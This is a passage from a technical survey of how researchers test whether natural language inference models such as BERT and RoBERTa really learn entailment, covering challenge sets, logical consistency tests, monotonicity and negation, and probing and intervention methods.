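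The improvement is limited evidence about the original model, because debiased training produces a new set of weights, and the old weights still reject fewer than one in ten of the invalid inferences. It does show that MultiNLI contains enough information, and BERT enough background knowledge, for BERT to learn a better rule, though the researchers also added information by specifying which patterns the training procedure should discount. Even then, BERT's measured reliance on those patterns fell by only about half (51.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points).

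### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that unreliable and biased systems score too highly on standard benchmarks, but they doubt that adversarial, out-of-distribution test sets are the right response. They argue that such test sets guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They would prefer larger, better-designed benchmarks with more reliable labels and better handling of social bias.

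The objection is strong against ANLI, whose test items were selected because particular models got them wrong. For instance, the first round consists of items that BERT got wrong, so its 0% there can't be fairly compared with another model's score.

HANS is easier to defend. Its templates come from a hypothesis about which shortcut models use, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of the pairs. This design doesn't guarantee a low score, as RoBERTa's results show. A HANS score can be good evidence about whether a model follows the overlap rule, because testing that requires pairs on which the rule and entailment disagree, and a representative sample of ordinary text contains hardly any. Bowman and Dahl are right that the score is a poor measure of general ability, since HANS is nothing like a representative sample.

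### What a pass or a failure licenses

Suppose we start out thinking that a model is equally likely to be following the overlap rule, the order rule or entailment. If it correctly rejects a whole set of sentences with subject and object swapped, we can exclude the overlap rule. The order rule and entailment would both lead to this result, so each now has a probability of one half. If the model accepts the swapped sentences instead, we can exclude both the order rule and entailment. Systematic failure is therefore direct evidence against the claim that the model follows the general rule, but success excludes only the alternatives that would have led to failure.

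A failure on other data counts as evidence that a model hasn't learned entailment and contradiction only if people do well on the same items, the labels follow the convention the model learned, and the errors are systematic. Researchers should also repeat the training before they attribute the failure to a type of model. Even a clear failure could be due to the data, the training procedure or the model.

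A higher score can also be misleading if the model has only started giving one answer more often. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, prompted GPT-4o with HANS pairs, with and without a graph of each sentence's meaning in text form. The graphs raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%, but they did so by exaggerating small differences between the sentences, which made the model reject more inferences of every kind. On MultiNLI, adding the graphs lowered accuracy from 91% to 75%.

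Passing several different tests is better evidence than passing one, because fewer rival rules would pass them all. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment, RoBERTa with ordinary training rejected 80.5% of the invalid lexical overlap inferences in HANS. The order rule would also score about 80%, because HANS has five kinds of these inferences in equal numbers and, judging by the published examples, the rule gets every kind right except passives. On the invalid subsequence inferences, where the order rule always fails, RoBERTa scored 30.2%.

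## Whether a model's answers fit together logically

A challenge set compares each of a model's answers with a correct label that somebody has to supply. Researchers can also compare the answers with one another. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, give three example sentences: "The girl plays with a red ball", "The girl plays with a ball" and "The girl plays". Suppose a model answers that the first entails the second and the second entails the third, but that the first does not entail the third. Logical entailment is transitive, so we can tell that at least one of the three answers is wrong without knowing the correct label of any pair.

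Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's answers are logically consistent, because benchmarks score each pair separately. Contradiction is symmetric, so a model that understands it should still answer "contradiction" when the two sentences are swapped. A model that gives this answer in only one order may be relying on something else, such as a cue in the hypothesis.

Consistency alone is not enough either, because a model that answered "neutral" to every pair would never violate symmetry or transitivity. A consistency test is therefore informative only about a model that is also accurate.

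### Early tests of symmetry and transitivity

Minervini and Riedel trained ESIM and DAM, the models from the earlier tests, and the weaker cBiLSTM on SNLI. They then used sentences from SNLI's training set to count how often each model broke a rule when the rule applied.

| Rule | cBiLSTM (% broken) | DAM (% broken) | ESIM (% broken) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every sentence entails itself | 23.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
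| If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A | 46.2 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| If A entails B, then B does not contradict A | 12.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| If A is neutral toward B, then B does not contradict A | 18.9 | 16.3 | 10.1 |

They then trained the networks further with a penalty for breaking the rules. For symmetry, the penalty is the difference between the probabilities of contradiction in the two orders. If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the penalty is 0.7. Violations fell drastically, but ESIM's accuracy on SNLI rose only from 87.25% to 87.55%, so a model can become much more consistent with almost no change in its benchmark score.

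Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, ran similar tests on BERT. One of their rules combines entailment with contradiction. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence should contradict the third. After fine-tuning on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT scored about 90% on SNLI. But on 100,000 triples of photo captions, drawn at random from the same topics, it broke this rule in about half of the cases where the rule applied.

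They also report a 60% violation rate for symmetry, which they describe as BERT's chance of being inconsistent on the reversed pair. Their published counts for one training run imply a lower chance. BERT labeled 26,803 pairs a contradiction in at least one order and 10,712 of them in both, so 60% of those pairs were inconsistent. But when BERT labeled a pair a contradiction in a given order, it gave the reversed pair a different label only 43% of the time. The other label was usually neutral, and in about 8% of cases it was entailment.

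A penalty for inconsistency again reduced the violations without lowering accuracy, but much of the improvement came from BERT answering "neutral" more often. The number of pairs it labeled neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425. Violations of the Berlin rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, mainly because BERT had mostly stopped giving the two answers that make the rule apply. When the rule did apply, BERT still broke it 46.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% before. These results don't show that BERT had learned how entailment and contradiction combine, although "neutral" may often be the right answer for randomly paired captions.

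### Three readings of the labels

The rules a model should obey depend on exactly how the labels are defined. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares three definitions. In its notation, *a* is the premise, *b* is the hypothesis, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction |
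| --- | --- | --- |
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) |
| Strict conditional with a possible premise | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) |

On each reading, a pair is neutral if it is neither an entailment nor a contradiction. The second reading is the usual definition of logical entailment. The third comes from how SNLI was built. Every premise is the caption of a real photo, so it describes something that can happen, and a model trained on SNLI never learns how to label pairs with a premise like "The door is open and not open".

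If entailment and contradiction are defined with the material conditional, the "if … then" of basic logic, no pair can be neutral. A neutral pair with premise *a* and hypothesis *b* would need both a → b and a → ¬b to be false. The first is false only when *b* is false, and the second only when *b* is true, so they can't both be false. Blanck and colleagues point out that some earlier papers on NLI had defined entailment and contradiction this way.

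The strict conditional avoids the problem because it covers more than one situation. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is neutral toward the hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" because, among the situations where the premise is true, the hypothesis is true in some and false in others.

Contradiction is symmetric on the second reading. The formula □(a → ¬b) means that *a* and *b* are not both true in any possible situation. Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change that meaning, so if *a* contradicts *b*, then *b* contradicts *a*.

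On the third reading, *a* contradicts *b* if *a* is possible and the two are never true together. *b* may not contradict *a* in return, because *b* may be impossible. For example, "A man is reading" contradicts "A man is reading and not reading", but in the reverse order the premise is impossible, so the pair counts as neutral. The third reading does guarantee the weaker result that *b* does not entail *a*. If it did, there would be a situation in which *b* was true, and *a* would be true in it too, but the two are never true together.

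### A test on reversed and recombined pairs

Blanck and colleagues used these differences to test which reading better fits a model trained on SNLI. For this they needed sentences that appear in several pairs. SNLI already has up to three hypotheses for each caption. To chain pairs together, they gave SNLI hypotheses to the language model DeepSeek-R1 as if they were captions, and had it write a new sentence for each of the three labels. If *a* is a caption, *b* a worker's hypothesis and *c* a new sentence, the labels of (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*) restrict the possible labels of (*a*, *c*) and (*c*, *a*).

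They tested a version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI and some of the new pairs. Its F1 score on SNLI, a measure similar to accuracy, was 90.7. The results below show how the model labeled pairs in reverse order when it had labeled the original pairs correctly.

| Original label | Reversed: entailment (%) | Reversed: contradiction (%) | Reversed: neutral (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | 0.4 | 79.5 | 20.1 |
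| Entailment | 8.4 | 2.4 | 89.1 |
| Neutral | 12.8 | 8.7 | 78.5 |

The second reading implies that all the reversed contradictions should also be contradictions, and the model labeled 79.5% of them that way. The third reading implies only that they are not entailments, and the model's labels were consistent with this in 99.6% of cases. Blanck and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the third reading is closer to what the model learned.

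The two percentages are not directly comparable, because "not entailment" allows two of the three labels. Random guessing would satisfy it 67% of the time, compared with 33% for "contradiction". The other rows of the table give a better baseline than random guessing. When the original pair was not a contradiction, the model still gave an answer other than "entailment" for 87% to 92% of the reversed pairs, but it answered "contradiction" for only 2% to 9% of them. The 79.5% is therefore much further above its baseline than the 99.6% is.

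A more basic difficulty is that the second and third readings differ only if a premise is impossible. If every sentence could be true, adding ◇a changes nothing, and contradiction is symmetric on both readings. Blanck and colleagues do not say exactly which situations count as possible, but SNLI's false hypotheses are generally ordinary sentences like "The pets are sitting on a couch", which is false of the photo but could be true of another. The third reading could explain the 20.1% of neutral answers only if about a fifth of these hypotheses were impossible. A more direct test would give the model impossible premises and check whether it tends to answer "neutral".

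A better explanation is that the model labeled reversed pairs neutral when it was unclear whether the two sentences described the same people. Blanck and colleagues examined 50 reversed pairs the model had labeled neutral and 50 it had labeled contradictions. In 25 of the neutral pairs, but only 8 of the contradictions, the premise contained a phrase like "the man" and the hypothesis "a man", which makes it less clear that the two are the same person. Another 7 of the neutral pairs could reasonably count as neutral in both orders. Length may also have contributed, since the hypothesis in a reversed pair is a full caption, and longer hypotheses in SNLI are more often neutral.

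Across all their tests, Blanck and colleagues find that the third reading fits the model's answers better, but that the contributions of the two readings can't yet be fully separated. The model's answers also agreed in 99.5% of cases with a rule that is valid only on the second reading: if *a* contradicts *b*, and *b* is neutral toward *c*, then *c* does not entail *a*.

### Consistency without comparing the sentences

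The model did even better on chains of sentences than on reversed pairs. The last row of this table is about two hypotheses for the same caption.

| Known labels | New pair | Entailment (%) | Contradiction (%) | Neutral (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a entails b, b entails c | a, c | 96.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | a, c | 0.7 | 98.3 | 1.0 |
| a neutral toward b, b entails c | a, c | 59.0 | 3.0 | 38.0 |
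| a neutral toward b, b contradicts c | a, c | 0.3 | 87.1 | 12.6 |
| a entails b, a contradicts c | b, c | 0.4 | 82.1 | 17.5 |

The second row shows results for the Berlin rule. BERT broke it about half the time on random captions, while this model broke it in fewer than 2% of cases. Blanck and colleagues tested this model on closely related sentences and left out cases in which it had got an original pair wrong.

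They also noticed that when a hypothesis reappears in a new pair, the model tends to give it the same label as before. In every row of the table, *c* is the hypothesis in both an original pair and the new pair, and the model's most common answer is the old label. Logic requires the old label in the first two rows. In the fourth row, logic rules out only entailment, yet the model answered "contradiction" 87.1% of the time.

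This matters because a classifier given only the hypothesis would pass all these tests and never break the Berlin rule or any of Li and colleagues' other transitivity rules. Its answer would depend only on *c*, so if it labeled (*b*, *c*) a contradiction, it would label (*a*, *c*) a contradiction too, regardless of how the sentences were related. A hypothesis-only version of Blanck and colleagues' model had an F1 score of about 70 on SNLI and 77 on DeepSeek-R1's sentences, so much of the consistency on chains could come from cues in the hypothesis. Reversing a pair is a better test because it changes which sentence is the hypothesis.

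The full model did use the premise. In the third row, it kept the label "entailment" in only 59% of cases, whereas a hypothesis-only classifier would have kept it every time. A sentence can also correctly keep its label when the premise changes. For example, if *c* says that the puppies are asleep, it contradicts both a caption about dogs running and a more detailed sentence about puppies running for a stick.

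The last row shows how easily researchers could mistake this tendency for logic. Blanck and colleagues show that a rule Jang and colleagues proposed in 2022 is not generally valid. Under that rule, if *a* entails *b* and contradicts *c*, then *b* must contradict *c*. "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays" and contradicts "The girl has no ball", but the last two sentences don't contradict each other, because a girl can play without a ball. The model's answers fit the invalid rule in 82.1% of cases, more often than they fit the rule that contradiction is symmetric.

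### Splitting a hypothesis into smaller claims

Another kind of test looks inside a single hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, had a language model split hypotheses from SNLI into *atoms*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. In one pair, the premise is that a father and his daughter are riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, and its atoms have these labels:

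| Atom | Relation to the premise |
| --- | --- |
| There are two people | Entailment |
| The two people are men | Contradiction |
| There are people cutting | Entailment |
| There are people cutting grass | Entailment |
| There is a method of cutting grass | Entailment |
| The method of cutting grass is by hand | Contradiction |

A model's answer for the whole hypothesis should fit its answers for the atoms. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom. If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom. If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and the premise must not contradict any atom.

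The first requirement is transitivity again, since the hypothesis entails each of its atoms. The second is not strictly valid. For example, "Only one of the two girls is wearing a hat" contradicts "The tall girl and the short girl are wearing hats", but it is neutral toward both atoms, "The tall girl is wearing a hat" and "The short girl is wearing a hat". Such cases are probably rare among photo captions.

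Srikanth and Rudinger prompted six language models with 1,000 pairs from SNLI's test set and 12 solved examples. To avoid blaming a model for badly written atoms, they used only those that the model itself accepted as following from the hypothesis. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs (%) | Inconsistent, all pairs (%) | Inconsistent, correct whole-pair label (%) | Inconsistent, wrong whole-pair label (%) |
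| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 53.1 |

Even when the label for the whole pair was correct, these models' answers were logically inconsistent in 10% to 20% of cases. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate but less consistent than GPT-4o. Inconsistency was much more common when the label was wrong, so it could be used to flag unreliable answers.

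Some of the inconsistency comes from the method. In one case, the premise describes a man cycling on a paved trail, and the hypothesis is "The man is riding on the sidewalk". GPT-4o correctly answered "neutral", but it did not judge that the hypothesis entails "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk", so Srikanth and Rudinger had to drop that atom. All the remaining atoms followed from the premise, which made "neutral" look inconsistent. In a sample of 50 inconsistent cases, 6 involved a wrongly rejected atom. Srikanth and Rudinger also mention that the atoms have unusual grammar for SNLI and sometimes don't make clear that "the man" in one sentence is the man in the other.

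The results depend heavily on how hypotheses are split into atoms. Huang built Atomic-SNLI with a different program, which left 89% of SNLI's test hypotheses as a single atom. Combining the answers for atoms by strict logical rules therefore lowered a DeBERTa model's overall accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.7%. The drop was much larger for the 881 hypotheses with two atoms. On these, a small version of DeBERTa trained on atomic pairs scored 77% when Huang combined its answers by the strict rules, while judging whole sentences gave 88%.

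The need to combine answers explains only part of the drop. Each additional atom adds a chance for error, because one wrong answer can change the result. The small model recognized 91% of entailed hypotheses that had a single atom. If it did equally well on each atom of a longer hypothesis, and its errors were independent, it should recognize about 82% of those with two atoms and 74% of those with three. It recognized only 49% and 21%, respectively. Either the decomposition sometimes produces claims that the premise does not support, or the model is worse at judging parts of complex sentences than at judging simple sentences that people wrote.

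### Rewording a logic question

Newer prompted models can also be highly accurate but inconsistent. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four rewordings of each. One rewording of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" was "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Most rewordings left the correct answer unchanged, while some reversed it.

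In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. If its errors on the rewordings had been equally rare and independent, the figure would have been about 95%. Turning a sentence into the passive voice hardly affected its accuracy. It erred most often on the *contrapositive*, which replaces "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

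High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4%, and o4-mini, a model designed to reason before answering, reached 96.9%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both with and without high reasoning effort. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 much better at nested negation, but it then answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about quantifiers. Gu and Chen count all 119 as errors. If some of these questions ask whether "all" implies "some", that answer may be defensible, because in modern logic "all unicorns have horns" can be true even though there are no unicorns, so it doesn't imply that some unicorns have horns.

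### Whether people would pass the same tests

People are inconsistent too. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crowd workers who labeled SICK followed this rule less consistently than language models did on mathematical sentences. The language models labeled 49 of 495 pairs as contradictions in only one direction.

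In Blanck and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labeled 20 recombined pairs of the form (*a*, *c*) without knowing which labels the rules allowed. They agreed on a label that the rules exclude for 5 of the pairs, while a version of their model broke the rules on only 1% to 7% of similar pairs. The human figure is very rough, and some of the original labels may have been wrong, since the two annotators also disagreed with the intended label for 4 of 20 pairs written by a language model. But if the model is more consistent than people on these chains, its tendency to keep a hypothesis's old label is a likely reason.

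The gold labels can be inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent, because they are majority votes. Suppose three people label the pairs formed by three sentences:

| | a and b | b and c | a and c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Second person | Entailment | Neutral | Neutral |
| Third person | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral |
| Majority | Entailment | Entailment | Neutral |

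Nobody has broken transitivity, but the majority has. A model that perfectly predicted the majority labels would fail the test.

Textual entailment also need not be transitive. Korman and colleagues illustrated this with a proof of at least 100 steps, but two steps are enough to break transitivity if a hypothesis only has to be most likely true. "A penguin is standing on the ice" entails "A bird is standing on the ice". Someone who reads only the second sentence might infer that the animal can fly, while someone who reads the first would infer that it can't. Contradiction need not be symmetric either. If Maria bought a lottery ticket, she most likely didn't win the lottery, but if she won, she almost certainly bought a ticket. On a purely probabilistic standard, the pair would be a contradiction in one order and an entailment in the other.

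These objections apply to some violations more than others. SNLI's workers had to write sentences that were "definitely" true or false, which should exclude the lottery pair. An answer of "contradiction" in one order and "neutral" in the other may come from reasonable doubt about whether two sentences describe the same man. An answer of "contradiction" in one order and "entailment" in the other is much harder to justify. Blanck and colleagues' model gave such answers for 0.4% of reversed contradictions and 2.4% of reversed entailments.

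A model that denies that a sentence entails itself is wrong by any standard. In de Paiva and colleagues' tests, this happened with 3 of 2,312 mathematical sentences. In one case, the model correctly explained that the premise and hypothesis were identical, but then concluded that the pair was neutral because there was no inference between them.

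## Negation, monotonicity and evidence from inside the models

Premise 4 says that a system has the concept of entailment if it follows the right rule widely enough. The imaginary program that looks up every answer in a table is a possible counterexample. To say what it lacks, we need an account of what having a concept requires beyond correct answers. We also need a way to check whether a real model meets those requirements. Much of the research on these questions has studied negation, because logic describes exactly how a word like "not" changes which inferences are valid. Researchers can therefore write down a correct procedure and compare it with what happens inside a model.

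### Criteria for having a concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed five conditions in 1998. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used them to design tests for neural networks:

- Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, and the whole gets its content from its parts.
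- People learn many of them.
- Different people can have the same concept.

The lookup table fails at least the first and third conditions. Each of its answers is a separate entry, and no part of the program both represents contradiction and helps produce the answers.

Lovering and Pavlick ran four tests on five image classifiers. The classifiers learned 18 made-up words, each for a combination of a shape, a layout and a type of outline. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of smooth ovals. Three of the tests examined a classifier's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes before giving an answer.

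| Test | What a model has to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Change its label when the relevant feature of the image changes | About 98% correct |
| Same type | Represent "oval" in a way that one detector can recognize in new combinations | Well above chance |
| Modular | Keep the information about layout when researchers remove the information about shape | Mostly passed |
| Causal | Stop telling shapes apart when researchers remove the information about shape | All five models failed |

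In the causal test, the classifiers still told ovals from rectangles after the method removed one direction from the hidden states. They may have relied on shape information that the detectors did not use. But removing only one direction may not have removed all the information that the detectors used.

One objection is that behavior alone should decide whether a model has learned a concept. Nobody examines people's brains before crediting them with a concept, and if two systems would answer every possible question the same way, it seems we should credit both or neither. Lovering and Pavlick partly agree. They hold that a system should be judged by what it does and why, not by whether it stores symbols or lists of numbers. In their view, a neural network could carry out the same procedure as a symbolic program.

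The objection is strongest when it refers to all possible behavior. No test covers all of it, so even someone who cares only about behavior has a reason to look inside a model. Knowing what procedure the model uses can help them predict its answers to untested questions.

Others reject the behavioral view altogether. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, recall a 1988 argument by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn about *systematicity*. Anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat", and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this ability depends on how a mind represents the sentences. A system without structured representations might get both sentences right, but nothing would guarantee it.

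### How negation reverses an inference

"Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but with "no" the inference runs the other way, and "No animals bark" entails "No dogs bark". Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, define the two patterns by treating a sentence with a gap, such as "Some … bark", as a function f:

- f is *upward monotone* if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever every X is a Y.
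- f is *downward monotone* if f(Y) entails f(X) whenever every X is a Y.

Words like "every" behave differently in different parts of a sentence. "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket", which is more specific about the person but less specific about the ticket. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list the patterns for common words:

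| Word | Noun phrase after it | Rest of the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| some, many, several | Upward | Upward |
| every, all, each | Downward | Upward |
| no, few, at most three | Downward | Downward |
| most, both | Neither | Upward |
| exactly three | Neither | Neither |

Two reversing words cancel each other. "All workers joined for a dinner" entails "All new workers joined for a dinner", but "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner". "All" reverses the direction of entailment for "workers", and "not" reverses it again. In sentences without words like "most" or "exactly", a position is therefore upward if an even number of reversing words affect it and downward if the number is odd. This procedure covers an unlimited number of sentences, so a model that uses it should handle combinations it has never seen.

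### Upward and downward inferences in MED

In their 2019 study, Yanaka and colleagues introduced the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which has 5,382 sentence pairs. Crowd workers created most of the pairs by making part of a sentence more specific, and others came from linguistics publications. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, alone and together with HELP, a set of 36,000 automatically generated monotonicity examples.

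| Training data | Upward (%) | Downward (%) | Neither (%) | All (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 44.7 |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |

The task has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so 22.8% is far below chance. A model that treated every context as upward monotone would show this pattern.

So would a model that accepted a hypothesis when it was shorter than the premise. Pairs with "or" help separate these explanations, because adding "or" makes a phrase longer but less specific. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", but BERT got only 4.2% of such upward pairs right. It got 80.4% of the downward pairs with "or" right, such as "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold", which entails "Not many campers have caught a cold". BERT without HELP therefore seems to have relied partly on length.

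HELP greatly improved the downward score but may have taught BERT another shortcut. On pairs with two reversals, BERT's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7%. It may have learned to reverse the inference once if the pair contained any reversing words, however many there were. BERT also seemed not to distinguish "few" from "a few". When Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few" in items that every model had got wrong, BERT gave the same answers, although the correct answers had changed.

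BERT had little opportunity to learn the downward pattern from MultiNLI, whose training data contains only 77 downward inferences. People also find such items difficult or odd. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 15,339 pairs that other workers had written, and all three chose the logically correct label for only 22% of the pairs. The figure is low partly because they could also call a pair unnatural. The crowdsourced part of MED comes from this 22%, so most of BERT's errors on that part are on items that people found clear.

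### Unseen combinations

In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tried to rule out gaps in the training data by controlling which patterns it contained. The data paired one quantifier with every kind of change to the sentence, and every quantifier with one kind of change. For example, it might include "Some small dogs ran" entailing "Some dogs ran", and "No animals ran" entailing "No dogs ran". The model was then tested on whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran", which combines a familiar quantifier with a familiar change.

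BERT scored about 75% on these new combinations, where guessing gives 50%. When the training data also paired one more upward and one more downward quantifier with every kind of change, BERT reached 100% on the remaining quantifiers. It apparently sorted quantifiers into two groups and applied what it had learned about each group.

Accuracy depended heavily on sentence structure. It dropped significantly when the sentences began with an extra adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", although the adverb doesn't affect the inference. Clauses inside other clauses were harder still. After training on sentences with at most one embedded clause, BERT scored 75% on sentences with two, 55% with three and 50% with four.

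BERT also failed to generalize from long sentences to short ones. After training only on sentences with two embedded clauses, it scored 100% on new sentences of that kind but about 50% on simple ones like "Some dogs ran". People who can work out the long sentences from their parts should find the short ones easy. By Fodor's third condition, this is strong evidence that BERT had not learned the inference as a combination of reusable parts.

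Fu and Frank (2023), in *SETI*, also found that success at combining inferences depends on the training data. "He realizes a boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water" because people can realize only what is true and every boy is a kid. Six pretrained models could combine two such steps in new ways if their training had included examples of how such steps combine. Without those examples, they scored 40 to 100 percentage points lower, though adding a few improved their scores greatly.

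Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether two language models could find the negation word in a sentence and its *scope*, the part of the sentence it affects. Understanding negation requires both skills. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". The prompt included ten solved examples, and the baseline was a simple rule.

| Task | GPT-J-6B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Simple rule (%) |
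| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Mark each token with 0 or 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Qwen3-4B copied out the whole scope of the negation 76% of the time but named its last word only 33% of the time, though a model that can do the first should be able to do the second. But the models had to work out each task from examples, without instructions, so some of the errors may come from misunderstanding it. Marking every token with a 0 or 1 also requires precise counting.

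Yanaka and Yamamoto then looked for an internal representation of each task. They averaged the hidden activity that the ten examples produced over many prompts, and inserted the average while the model processed a sentence without examples. If the model then performs the task, the inserted activity must carry information about what to do. For finding the negation word, this worked on up to about 90% of the items that GPT-J-6B could solve with examples, and on about 80% for Qwen3-4B. For scope, the figure was between 0% and 50%. Scope may be harder to represent in this way, but the scope answers were also often longer, which could have caused the difference.

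### Probes and interchange interventions

Two methods let researchers test for a more specific procedure inside a model. *Probing* checks whether a hidden state contains information about a feature, such as whether a context is upward or downward:

1. Run the model on many sentences and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and word.
2. Label each recorded state with the correct value of the feature.
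3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the value from some of the states, and test it on the rest.
4. Train another probe on random labels. If it does equally well, the probe may simply be memorizing.

The gap between the two probes' accuracies is called *selectivity*. Even a probe with high selectivity shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether the model uses the information:

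1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task and computes some intermediate value.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run the model on both.
3. Run the model on the base again, but replace part of its hidden state with the same part from the source. Let the model finish its computation.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if its intermediate value came from the source. Check whether the model gives that answer.

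*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used both methods on a dataset called MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). Its 2,678 pairs come from SNLI sentences in which one noun was replaced with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the reverse pair is neutral. Without "not", the labels would switch. The word "not" affects the replaced noun in 1,202 of the pairs.

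BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on those with it. Ignoring "not" would have given a similar score of about 6% on the negated pairs, so BERT clearly used the relation between the nouns but did not reverse the inference. Adding MultiNLI to the training data hardly changed the results, although some 18,000 of its pairs have a negation in both sentences.

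Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others whose changed nouns were not in the training pairs. Its accuracy rose to 90.0%, and it still scored 90.5% on SNLI. ESIM reached 96.2% on the negated pairs, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. All the new training pairs contained "not", so ESIM may have learned to reverse these inferences even in sentences without it. This is less likely for BERT, which stayed accurate on SNLI, where many labels depend on inferences like the one from "dog" to "animal".

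The suspected algorithm first computes an intermediate value, which is whether the noun in the hypothesis is more general or more specific than the noun in the premise. It then reverses that relation if the sentence contains "not". For example, the noun becomes more specific in the base pair, about children not holding plants or flowers, but more general in a source pair where "pugs" becomes "dogs". If the state copied from the source carries this relation, BERT's answer for the base should change from entailment to neutral.

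Geiger and colleagues could read the relation with probes from nearly all of the 36 places they examined, so the probes could not show where BERT used it. Their interventions were more informative. They tried all of the roughly 7 million combinations of base and source at the most promising place, the layer 3 state for the changed noun of the hypothesis, and found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs, in which every swap had the predicted effect.

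If each swap had succeeded at random half the time, Geiger and colleagues would have expected practically no groups larger than 20. But swaps between pairs about similar things probably succeed or fail together, which makes large groups less surprising. The 98 pairs use only 13 of the dataset's 69 specific nouns. The four groups also cover only 9% of MoNLI, while BERT answered 90% of the negated test pairs correctly. BERT may use the algorithm more widely at places the search did not cover, or it may rely on several narrower procedures. Geiger and colleagues conclude only that BERT contains part of a theory of negation.

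### Monotonicity features in trained models

Rozanova and colleagues trained one probe to predict the monotonicity direction of a sentence frame and another to predict the relation between two nouns. They combined frames like "I did not eat any … for breakfast" with noun pairs like "fruit" and "raspberries", and tested the probes on frames and noun pairs that were not used in training.

| Model | Extra training on HELP | Direction of context (%) | Relation between nouns (%) | Accuracy on MED (%) |
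| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | No | 59 | 84 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | Yes | 84 | 76 | 78.2 |
| BART-large, MultiNLI | No | 70 | 64 | 46.5 |
| BART-large, MultiNLI | Yes | 73 | 70 | 77.2 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | No | 73 | 51 | 49.4 |
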